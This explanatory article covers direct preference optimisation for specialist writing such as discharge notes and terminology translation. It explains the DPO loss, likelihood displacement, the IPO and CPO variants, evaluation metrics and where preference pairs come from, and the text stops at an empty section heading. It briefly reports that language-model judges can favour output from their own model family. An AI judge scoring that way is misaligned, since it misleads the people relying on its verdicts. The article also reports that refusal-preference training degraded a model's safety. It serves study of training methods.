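# Direct preference optimisation for specialist text, and how its gains over the base model are tested

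## What does it mean to tune a base model for specialist writing?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Developers apply it once a model already writes fluently, to change which of several possible wordings it produces. In specialist writing, much of the meaning depends on that choice. For example, if the diagnosis is acute kidney injury, the discharge note a hospital sends with a departing patient should use that term, because "kidney problem" doesn't tell the next doctor which condition the patient had. To test whether DPO brings a model closer to such text, researchers compare the tuned model with the base model, the one they started from, on test items kept out of training.

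### Tokens and log-probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Long technical words often break into several tokens. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili whose vocabulary has 65,029 tokens. They kept the vocabulary small because 150,000 tokens can take up more than 30% of the memory in a model with one billion parameters.

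At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A product of hundreds of small probabilities is unwieldy, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-probability of the answer, which is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more likely. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a draft note has reached the word "Diagnosis:" and each word after it is one token, which keeps the sums short.

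| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| acute kidney injury | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| kidney problem | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 | −2.12 |

This model is one and a half times as likely to write the lay phrase as the clinical one. It can already write the clinical phrase, since it gives "injury" a probability of 0.8 after "acute kidney". Tuning has to change the relative probability of the two phrases. Each extra token also adds a negative number to the total log-probability, so a long correct answer can have a lower total than a short vague one.

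### From pretraining to preference pairs

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on another 100 billion selected for mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, this and an extension to longer documents took about 47 days, while all the later tuning took about nine.

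A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

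Most of that difference begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers token by token. SFT is called instruction tuning when the examples cover many kinds of request, and it adapts the model to a particular field when they all come from that field. For the discharge note, an SFT example would have the patient's record as the prompt and a well-written note as the answer, and training would raise the probability of "acute", then "kidney", then "injury". The phrase "kidney problem", which isn't in the example, would become less likely only because the probabilities of the possible tokens at each step must sum to one.

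A preference pair trains the model on both phrases by matching one prompt with a chosen answer that uses "acute kidney injury" and a rejected answer that uses "kidney problem". Real pairs can be subtler. Vieira, Castaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied a close relative of DPO to the translation of software text into Brazilian Portuguese. In their example, "Press the Save button to store changes", the approved translation renders "store changes" as "armazenar as alterações", while the model's own draft has "gravar mudanças". A user would understand either one, and the pair records which the client wants.

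DPO widens the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy called the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. According to Lambert, SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, while preference training mostly shapes style and brings a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, DPO should help most where a specialist text differs from a general one in its wording. But in medicine, changing the wording can change the content. Acute kidney injury is a diagnosis with criteria, so a model that used the term for every kidney complaint would be wrong more often, even though it sounded more like a doctor.

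### Where DPO came from, and where it stands

Before 2023, developers usually trained language models on preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of answers, and developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward while keeping it close to its starting point, the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a simple classification loss on the pairs could optimise the same objective without a separate reward model or generating answers during training. Their experiments covered sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

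In 2026 DPO is commonly one of several training stages. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores outputs with an automatic check, such as comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. They report gains at each stage for their reasoning models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 260,000 for its chat counterpart. The order of stages varies. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO, whereas *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO run followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage, samples several answers to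 each prompt, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average while lowering that of the rest. GRPO therefore needs a way to score any new answer the model produces. DPO can run on stored pairs, which suits fields where no program can tell a good discharge note from a poor one but corrected drafts already exist.

### Three meanings of "base model"

Studies use "base model" for whatever they started from, and the starting points are far apart.

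Strictly, a base model is one that has only been pretrained. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025), a paper on translation models for 60 languages, uses the term this way. The team took the pretrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, continued pretraining on multilingual text, then added instruction tuning and preference optimisation. A gain over such a model includes the gain from learning to respond to requests at all.

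A model described as "pretrained only" may already have seen instruction data. Li and colleagues took one checkpoint and continued training it for 50,000 steps in two ways, once on natural text and once with 7% instruction data mixed in. The mixture raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21, and more than doubled the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 12.81 to 28.89. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, from 63.21 to 57.80. Ettinger and colleagues also openly put instruction data into the later part of base training. When developers do this without disclosing it, a "base" model is already partly tuned, and later tuning has less to add.

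Applied studies more often start from a model already instruction-tuned by its developer. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, call Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct-v2 their base models, and Vieira and colleagues also began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, a study from Amazon's translation group, began with GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI had released already tuned. These models can follow a request before the study begins, so a gain over them is stronger evidence of improvement on the specialist task. Savage and colleagues also use "base model" for the SFT model from which DPO starts.

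The third usage has the largest effect on the numbers. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) started with Tower Base 7B, a translation model that rendered 36.1% of specialist terms correctly on their English-German test set. They trained it on 123,518 post-edits, which are machine translations corrected by human translators, and used the resulting model, with an accuracy of 53.7%, as their baseline. The best further tuning, which combined supervised and preference objectives, reached 56.3%. This further tuning therefore added 2.6 percentage points, although the final model scored 20.2 points higher than the original Tower Base.

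### Base, SFT and DPO models on one test set

The remedy is to report all the stages side by side. Savage and colleagues did this on several clinical tasks, including open-ended medical exam questions. They used 4,095 of these questions for training, 456 for monitoring the training, 200 for development and 410 for testing. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned base model with SFT, used the development questions to pick the best SFT model, ran DPO on that model, and picked the best DPO model in the same way. They tested the base, SFT and DPO models on the 410 test questions only after making both selections.

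The team tried four learning rates and three values of beta, the setting that controls how closely DPO keeps a model to its reference. With that many candidates, some will do well on a given set of questions by luck, so choosing the best one on the test questions would have inflated its test score. The team chose it on a separate development set instead. All three models answer the same questions, so the team could compare them question by question, which is what the paired tests used to judge such gains do.

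For Llama 3, accuracy on these questions rose from 7% for the base model to 28% after SFT and 36% after DPO. The 8-point gain from the DPO stage may not be due to the rejected answers, because the DPO model also had more training than the SFT model on the same prompts and preferred answers. Separating the two effects would require another model given extra SFT instead of DPO. Berger and colleagues included roughly similar runs that used only supervised objectives.

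*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that training a model through a single sequence of stages cannot separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier ones. The team therefore trained models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT with DPO, SFT with GRPO, and SFT with both in either order. Few studies of specialist text make such comparisons, so their DPO gains are best read as gains over the particular SFT model they started from.

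### How researchers measure quality

The size of a gain also depends on the measure. The oldest automatic measures compare the output with a reference text that a person wrote or approved. BLEU counts shared runs of words and chrF counts shared runs of characters, while TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so a lower TER is better. These scores are quick to compute and repeatable, but they penalise correct wording that the reference doesn't use. If the reference reads "acute kidney injury", the vaguer "kidney problem" shares one word with it, but the standard abbreviation "AKI" shares none. Dhaipule and colleagues rejected overlap measures because their references were corrections of an older system's output, so a better translation could score worse by departing from them.

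COMET, a neural network trained on human judgments of translations, scores a translation against its source and a reference. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) notes that COMET tracks human opinion much more closely than BLEU does, though the study itself used CometKiwi, a related metric that needs no reference. COMET agrees less with people on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Berger and colleagues retrained it on their own company's quality ratings, which improved the agreement but made their scores impossible to compare with anyone else's. COMET also isn't very sensitive to a single wrong noun. In Berger and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 82.58 and the domain-trained baseline 83.14, a difference of about half a point, while their terminology scores differed by ten points.

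Term accuracy is the share of specialist terms translated with the required word. Berger and colleagues searched each translation for the dictionary term that the human post-editor had used, allowing for small differences such as plural endings. A dictionary term can be valid but wrong for the context. Their dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", depending on whether goods, data or a telephone call is being transferred. The baseline model produced a valid dictionary term 94.4% of the time and the right one 53.7% of the time.

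Researchers often ask experts to rate whole documents from 1 to 5. A rating can reflect things that no word count can measure, such as whether a summary left out the one finding that mattered, but an average of 4.2 doesn't show what went wrong in the weaker texts. Five-point ratings also don't always come from experts. Savage and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their summaries of discharge notes, while physicians marked the exam answers right or wrong.

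Translators can instead mark errors by category, usually under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Dhaipule and colleagues used a version with seven categories: legality, markup, terminology, local conventions such as date formats, style, accuracy and fluency. Each segment, typically a sentence or a short piece of interface text, passes or fails in each category, and the main score is the share of segments that pass all seven. That score can rise sharply when tuning fixes the one category that most segments were failing, even if another gets slightly worse, so it should be read alongside the results for each category.

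Marking by hand is slow, and language models prompted to score or compare outputs (LLM judges) now do much of it. Dhaipule and colleagues used a separate judge for each of the seven categories, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran them over 5,000 segments per language. They chose a judge model from a different family than the translator's because judges can favour output from their own family. Professional translators then marked 2,000 of the Hindi segments under the same categories to check the judges' verdicts.

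## How does direct preference optimisation change the model?

DPO training uses the log-probabilities that the model and its frozen reference copy assign to the two answers in a pair, and combines them in a formula derived from the older reinforcement-learning method. It doesn't use COMET, term accuracy or LLM judges, which all score finished text.

### The objective and its exact solution

Rafailov and colleagues started from the goal that RLHF already had, which is high reward without straying far from the reference model. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, P(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and P_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives it. If r(x, y) is the reward, training should find the P that maximises

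average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [P(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)]

Both averages are taken over answers that the model in training produces. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. Beta (β) sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of answer for which the reward is accurate, and it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

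The problem has an exact solution:

P*(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. P* maximises the objective because, for any P, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between P and P*. The first term doesn't depend on P, and the divergence is zero only when P is P*.

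In the discharge note example, which uses invented figures, the reference model gives "acute kidney injury" a probability of 0.08 and "kidney problem" 0.12, a ratio of 0.67. If the clinical phrase earns 0.1 more reward and β = 0.1, the solution multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.72. This raises it to 1.81, making the clinical phrase more likely. With β = 1, the same difference in reward raises the ratio only to 0.74.

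The formula cannot be used directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Even with the Bilibili model's small vocabulary, there are about 275 trillion possible three-token answers.

### From reward to loss

Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [P*(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward is therefore beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the best model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

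Direct preference optimisation models people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. This model gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead for answer 1 gives 73%. Both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction.

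What remains contains only quantities that a computer can calculate. Write y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. The margin is

margin = β log [P(y_w|x) / P_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [P(y_l|x) / P_ref(y_l|x)]

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(margin), which training averages over all pairs. The loss is low when the model, read as a reward model, makes the recorded preference likely. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this way of writing the reward rules out very little. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same choices and the same best model, and under mild assumptions every such family contains one that takes the log-ratio form.

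The gradient shows what a training step does. For one pair it is

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log P(y_w|x) − ∇ log P(y_l|x)]

and the optimiser moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The bracket combines a push towards the chosen answer with a push away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair by how wrong the model's current ranking is. It equals 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.88 when the rejected answer leads by 2, and 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, so training spends most of its effort on pairs that it still ranks badly. Beta scales the whole step. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting, it could make the language model degenerate.

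### A worked example with beta at 0.1

Log-probabilities here are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by 2.72. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The table shows the two kidney phrases at this starting point and at two possible end points.

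| | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss | P(acute kidney injury) | P(kidney problem) | P(anything else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.800 |
| Chosen answer rises | +1 nat | −4 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.780 |
| Chosen answer falls | −1 nat | −6 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.029 | 0.0003 | 0.970 |

The margin is 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 in the middle row and 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5 in the last row, so the losses are identical. But the model in the middle row writes the clinical phrase nearly three times as often as before, while the model in the last row writes it about a third as often as before.

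The starting loss is 0.693 for every pair, however strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer. A positive margin therefore means only that training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. If the reference model had made the lay phrase a thousand times more likely than the clinical one, the 5-nat improvement in the table would still leave the lay phrase almost seven times more likely. Developers often report the share of pairs with a positive margin as "reward accuracy", which can be high even when the model still writes the rejected wording.

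The example also shows that a larger beta limits how far the model moves. With β = 0.5, the same 5-nat gap gives a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.079 and a gradient weight of 0.08, so the pair now contributes little to training. With β = 0.1, the gap would have to reach 25 nats to give the same margin. However, beta does not affect whether the gap opens because the chosen answer becomes more likely or because both answers become less likely.

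The choice of reference model matters too. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the preference pairs had come from the SFT model, and used that model as the reference. Where no SFT model was available, they trained one on the chosen answers alone. This reduces the mismatch between the model that generated the pairs and the reference model. A similar mismatch arises in specialist work when a human expert has written the chosen answer.

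### Likelihood displacement

The last row of the table is a case of likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, for example if "AKI" replaces "acute kidney injury", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers, which in a discharge note could mean another diagnosis. Researchers have seen the effect often enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency of DPO to take the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers to zero.

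By the end of 2024, the possible causes proposed for the fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO included too little model capacity, interference among many examples or tokens, and the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment that removed most of these. Each prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They gave each model one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

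| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

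When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the probability mostly moved to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they were near-synonyms, it often moved to a word with the opposite meaning to both. Results were similar for models trained without the SFT stage.

The "squeezing effect", a popular explanation for why chosen answers lose probability, does not fit the one-token runs. When training pushes down a token, the way a model turns scores into probabilities makes the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to the probability they already have, so most of the freed probability goes to whichever token was already most likely. On this account, a chosen answer loses probability when something else is more likely. But Llama-3-8B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 before DPO, so squeezing should have protected that token, and its probability fell to 0.03.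 Squeezing is also doubtful here on algebraic grounds. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, its contributions from the chosen and rejected tokens cancel, and if each token's score could move independently, the chosen token could only gain. Squeezing remains possible in longer answers, at positions after the two have diverged, where only one answer's tokens follow a given context.

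Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the scores can't move independently. A model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden state, and scores each token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's own vector. A training step that changes the hidden state therefore changes all the scores at once. In an invented example, the hidden state and the token vectors are single numbers, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training increases the hidden state, because −1 is greater than −2. An increase of 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap between them as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

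For answers longer than a token, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Add up the hidden states along the chosen answer to get a vector H_w, do the same for the rejected answer to get H_l, and compute

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

When answers are compared by their hidden states, two nearly identical answers score close to zero, while answers with unrelated hidden states score far below zero. In two widely used preference datasets, high-scoring pairs contributed most to displacement. Other similarity measures, including ones based on shared tokens, did not identify the harmful pairs. Overlap in wording is therefore a warning sign at best, and developers need the model's hidden states to know which pairs are risky.

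Direct preference optimisation can also make a model's behaviour worse. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

### Similar pairs and spillover between examples

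In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how training on the chosen answer and training on the rejected one interfere within a pair. For each test pair in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that various models wrote and GPT-4 judged, they computed the direction in parameter space that would make the chosen answer more likely and the direction that would make the rejected one more likely. In 71.4% of pairs the two directions pointed broadly the same way, so a step that makes the rejected answer less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. Some pairs contain identical or nearly identical answers. In one, both answers are "Female." In another, the chosen answer differs mainly in calling Dan "the protagonist".

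Yang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the rejected answer's part of the margin by a number slightly below one. With a multiplier of 0.9, the two end points in the worked example no longer have the same margin. It is 0.46 where the chosen answer becomes more likely and 0.44 where it becomes less likely. The drawback is a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers, and Yang and colleagues show that this trade-off follows from the method. They recommend a multiplier close to one. That seems sensible for specialist text, since making a term more likely would be little use if it didn't also pull ahead of its rival.

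Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied interference between preference pairs. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to spillover, in which the update for one pair also shifts the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs, some in the wrong direction.

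Kim and colleagues found that a single pair behaved as intended, while Razin and colleagues found displacement with a single prompt. Differences in method help reconcile these results. Kim and colleagues took one training step, whereas Razin and colleagues kept training and recorded the largest fall at any point, using tokens they had picked for their meanings. Both mechanisms probably operate in a real run, and neither study establishes how much each contributes. Spillover is a particular worry in a specialist dataset because hundreds of prompts may come from the same hospital or software product, and a phrase that is right in one document can be the rejected wording in another.

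Kim and colleagues also argue more generally that the loss can't prevent displacement because it depends only on answers that appear in the data. If a model minimises the loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded answers to a prompt by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, however the difference is spread over other answers. In the kidney example, the DPO loss doesn't determine whether the remaining 97% goes to "AKI" or to a different disease.

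### Why pairs that differ by one term are hard

Corrected specialist text often produces pairs in which a single term changes. These pairs appear to isolate the preference, but training on them also affects the unchanged words that follow the term. Suppose that two versions of a 200-token discharge note differ only in the diagnosis near the top, where "acute kidney injury" is preferred to "kidney problem". The tokens before the diagnosis have the same context in both versions, so their contributions to the margin cancel exactly. At the diagnosis, the loss compares "acute" directly with "kidney", as intended. The words after the diagnosis are the same in both versions, but their contexts differ. The loss therefore raises the probability of "repeat creatinine in one week" after "acute kidney injury" and lowers the probability of the same words after "kidney problem".

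The hidden states in the two contexts are nearly the same, so these pushes largely cancel. The remainder has little to do with the diagnosis but still counts towards the margin. A 5-nat gap might be 4.5 nats at the diagnosis and 0.5 nats spread over the rest of the note, or the reverse. The loss is 0.474 in both cases, but the model has made much progress on the diagnosis only in the first.

*Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) analysed the same problem in systems that recommend items by generating a code for each one, token by token. Tokens after the position where two codes first differed altered both the size of the margin and the direction of the gradient, and standard DPO could not guarantee an improvement at that position. Li's version guarantees this improvement by applying the loss only there. Item codes are short and rigid, whereas a clinical sentence may carry its meaning in several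 places, so the guarantee may be less useful in prose. In terminology work, masking the loss to cover only the term's tokens follows a similar idea.

Work on factual errors is more relevant to specialist writing. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, used summaries containing small planted mistakes, such as "October" for "November". Their method labels each token as correct or corrupted, trains a small adapter inside the model to predict the labels, and keeps the adapter in place when the model generates text. Across 11 summarisation datasets from outside the training data, it had the best average factuality over three models, ahead of SFT and DPO. Training with the same kind of objective but only one right-or-wrong label per summary brought no similar benefit. The method also beat the alternatives on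 translation into and out of English when the test text differed from the training text. Finer labels can't be the whole reason, since a token-level version of DPO also did worse overall. Still, the comparison suggests that a single label for a whole answer is a weak training signal when only one word is wrong.

If similar pairs cause problems, developers could discard them, as Razin and colleagues did with their highest-scoring pairs, but in terminology work that could remove most of the useful data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, call such pairs "noisy" and propose using them as evidence about an underlying goal instead of fitting a fixed loss to each one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues more directly against discarding them. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and uses a training schedule based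 on difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed both CHES-based selection and two losses with extra terms to counter displacement. However, UltraFeedback contains general requests, and a difficult pair there may be one where the judge could have preferred either response. A post-edit that changes one term also produces a similar pair, but one response is clearly better, and the experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of pair.

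### Two variants: IPO and CPO

Many methods change one part of the DPO loss. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) includes β-DPO, which lets beta vary; R-DPO, which adds a term for the lengths of the two answers; and Step-DPO, which compares single reasoning steps that follow the same earlier steps. Two variants matter most for the evidence on specialist text.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance to a target. If h is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, before any multiplication by beta, the loss is

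(h − 1 / (2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5 nats, the same as the gap in the worked example. DPO would keep widening that gap, because its loss, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, so they look as though everyone would always choose the same answer. The Bradley-Terry model fits such a preference best with an infinite difference in reward. IPO penalises any gap beyond the target, which limits how far a pair can pull the model from its reference but doesn't stop the chosen answer's probability from falling. Both end points in the worked example have an IPO loss of zero, and Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

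Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Vieira and colleagues used for software translation, drops the reference model and adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

−log σ(β log P(y_w|x) − β log P(y_l|x)) − log P(y_w|x)

CPO uses no reference model, so training needs less memory, and the first term of its loss compares the two probabilities themselves instead of their change since the start. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers, which acts on displacement directly. For the kidney phrases with β = 0.1, the CPO loss begins at 3.24. It falls to 2.02 if the chosen phrase gains 1 nat and the rejected one loses 4, but rises to 4.02 if the chosen phrase loses 1 nat and the rejected one loses 6. DPO and IPO treat these two outcomes as equal. Because CPO includes supervised training, a gain from CPO over an SFT model is weaker evidence that the rejected answers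 are useful than a gain from DPO would be.

Developers can add the likelihood term while keeping the reference model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving the term a weight of 0.5 and describing it as a way to reduce displacement. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is a reason not to rely on that term alone.

### Does DPO add one fixed direction to the model's activations?

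The arithmetic of hidden states has led some researchers to a simple picture of what DPO leaves behind. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, begin with two candidate tokens after the same prompt. The difference between their log-probabilities equals the hidden state multiplied by the difference between the two token vectors. For that pair of tokens, then, the most efficient way to widen the gap is always to move the hidden state in the same direction. With a further approximation from earlier work, they describe the effect of DPO as

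new hidden state ≈ old hidden state + α × d

where d is nearly the same vector for every prompt and α is its strength. This is how a steering vector works, which researchers add to a model's activations (its internal values as it processes text) to change its behaviour without retraining it. Researchers have also extracted such a vector from a DPO-tuned model. Adding it to the original model reproduced most of the tuned behaviour, and subtracting it from the tuned model nearly restored the original.

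Jafari and colleagues note that for whole answers, the equation holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first differ. It also doesn't imply a shared direction when different pairs contrast different tokens, so treating the direction as shared is an approximation in that case. Their own method deliberately departs from this account by training adapters in the model's attention layers with the DPO loss, so that the resulting shift can change with the context.

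In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models that DPO had made less toxic. Neurons associated with toxic output accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, and the rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. This rules out the idea that DPO mainly switches off a few identifiable parts. It is compatible with the steering account, because a single direction in activation space can involve every neuron a little.

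Finding a direction also does not establish what it represents. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that worked for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. A vector extracted from a DPO model may therefore reproduce a clinical style at one strength and do something else at another.

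For specialist text, the idea that training shifts the model in one fixed direction is most plausible when all the pairs express one broad preference, such as for a formal register over a casual one. It is least plausible for terminology, because each pair contrasts different tokens. A shift that is the same for every prompt cannot by itself use context to choose among the German translations of "transfer" in Berger and colleagues' dictionary.

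## Where do preference pairs for specialist text come from?

A preference pair can teach a model only the differences between its two answers, and there are usually several. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chosen answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer than the rejected one. The label doesn't record which of these qualities made the answer better, and training can reinforce any of them. In a pair of discharge notes, the difference might be in the diagnosis, the layout or the length. Who or what wrote the two answers largely determines which differences dominate a dataset.

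### Choices between two outputs

The most direct way to get preference pairs is to show someone two outputs and ask which is better. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) did this for German text simplification in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*. They wanted models that suited people with intellectual disabilities, so they collected choices from 15 people with such disabilities and four simplification experts.

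The team first used SFT to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on news sentences and simpler versions of them. Each model then wrote 20 simplifications of each of 8,000 sentences, and 13 reviewers picked out about 3,000 pairs. Both texts in a pair had to follow from the original sentence, and the reviewers favoured pairs that carried the same information but simplified it in different ways. Both texts also came from the same model, so that preferences would not reflect differences in quality between models. The participants with intellectual disabilities chose the text they understood better, without seeing the original, so that they had less to read. Two of the experts also worked without seeing the original.

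The participants agreed with one another no more often than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between −0.02 and 0.02 for the participants and between 0.25 and 0.54 for the experts. When participants saw a pair again, most repeated their earlier choice barely more often than chance. They picked the left-hand text only 37% of the time, although the two texts were placed in random order. Some pairs were so similar that participants had trouble choosing, so these results need not mean that they had no preferences.

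DPO learned little from these labels. On held-out pairs, models trained on the participants' choices gave the preferred text a positive margin 44% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the experts' choices, the figure was 61%. The four most consistent participants and all four experts then compared new outputs from the DPO and SFT models, using 50 pairs per model. Gao and colleagues took the majority choice on each pair and applied a binomial test, which gives the probability of so many wins if both models were equally likely to win.

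No model trained on the participants' choices did significantly better than its SFT version. Of the three models trained on the experts' choices, one did significantly better with every expert counted. Another did so only when the researchers left out an expert who tended to prefer the SFT outputs. That expert could see the original sentences and had the highest self-agreement of the four experts, so this second result deserves little weight.

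The experts' choices made the texts easier to read. On a German readability scale that runs from 4 for very simple text to 15 for very complex text, one model's average fell from 6.5 to 4.0. However, its BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a human-written simplification, fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and Gao and colleagues interpret this as a loss of meaning. Readers can't tell what is missing without seeing the original, so an expert who compares two discharge notes should be able to see the patient's record.

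### An approved text against the model's own draft

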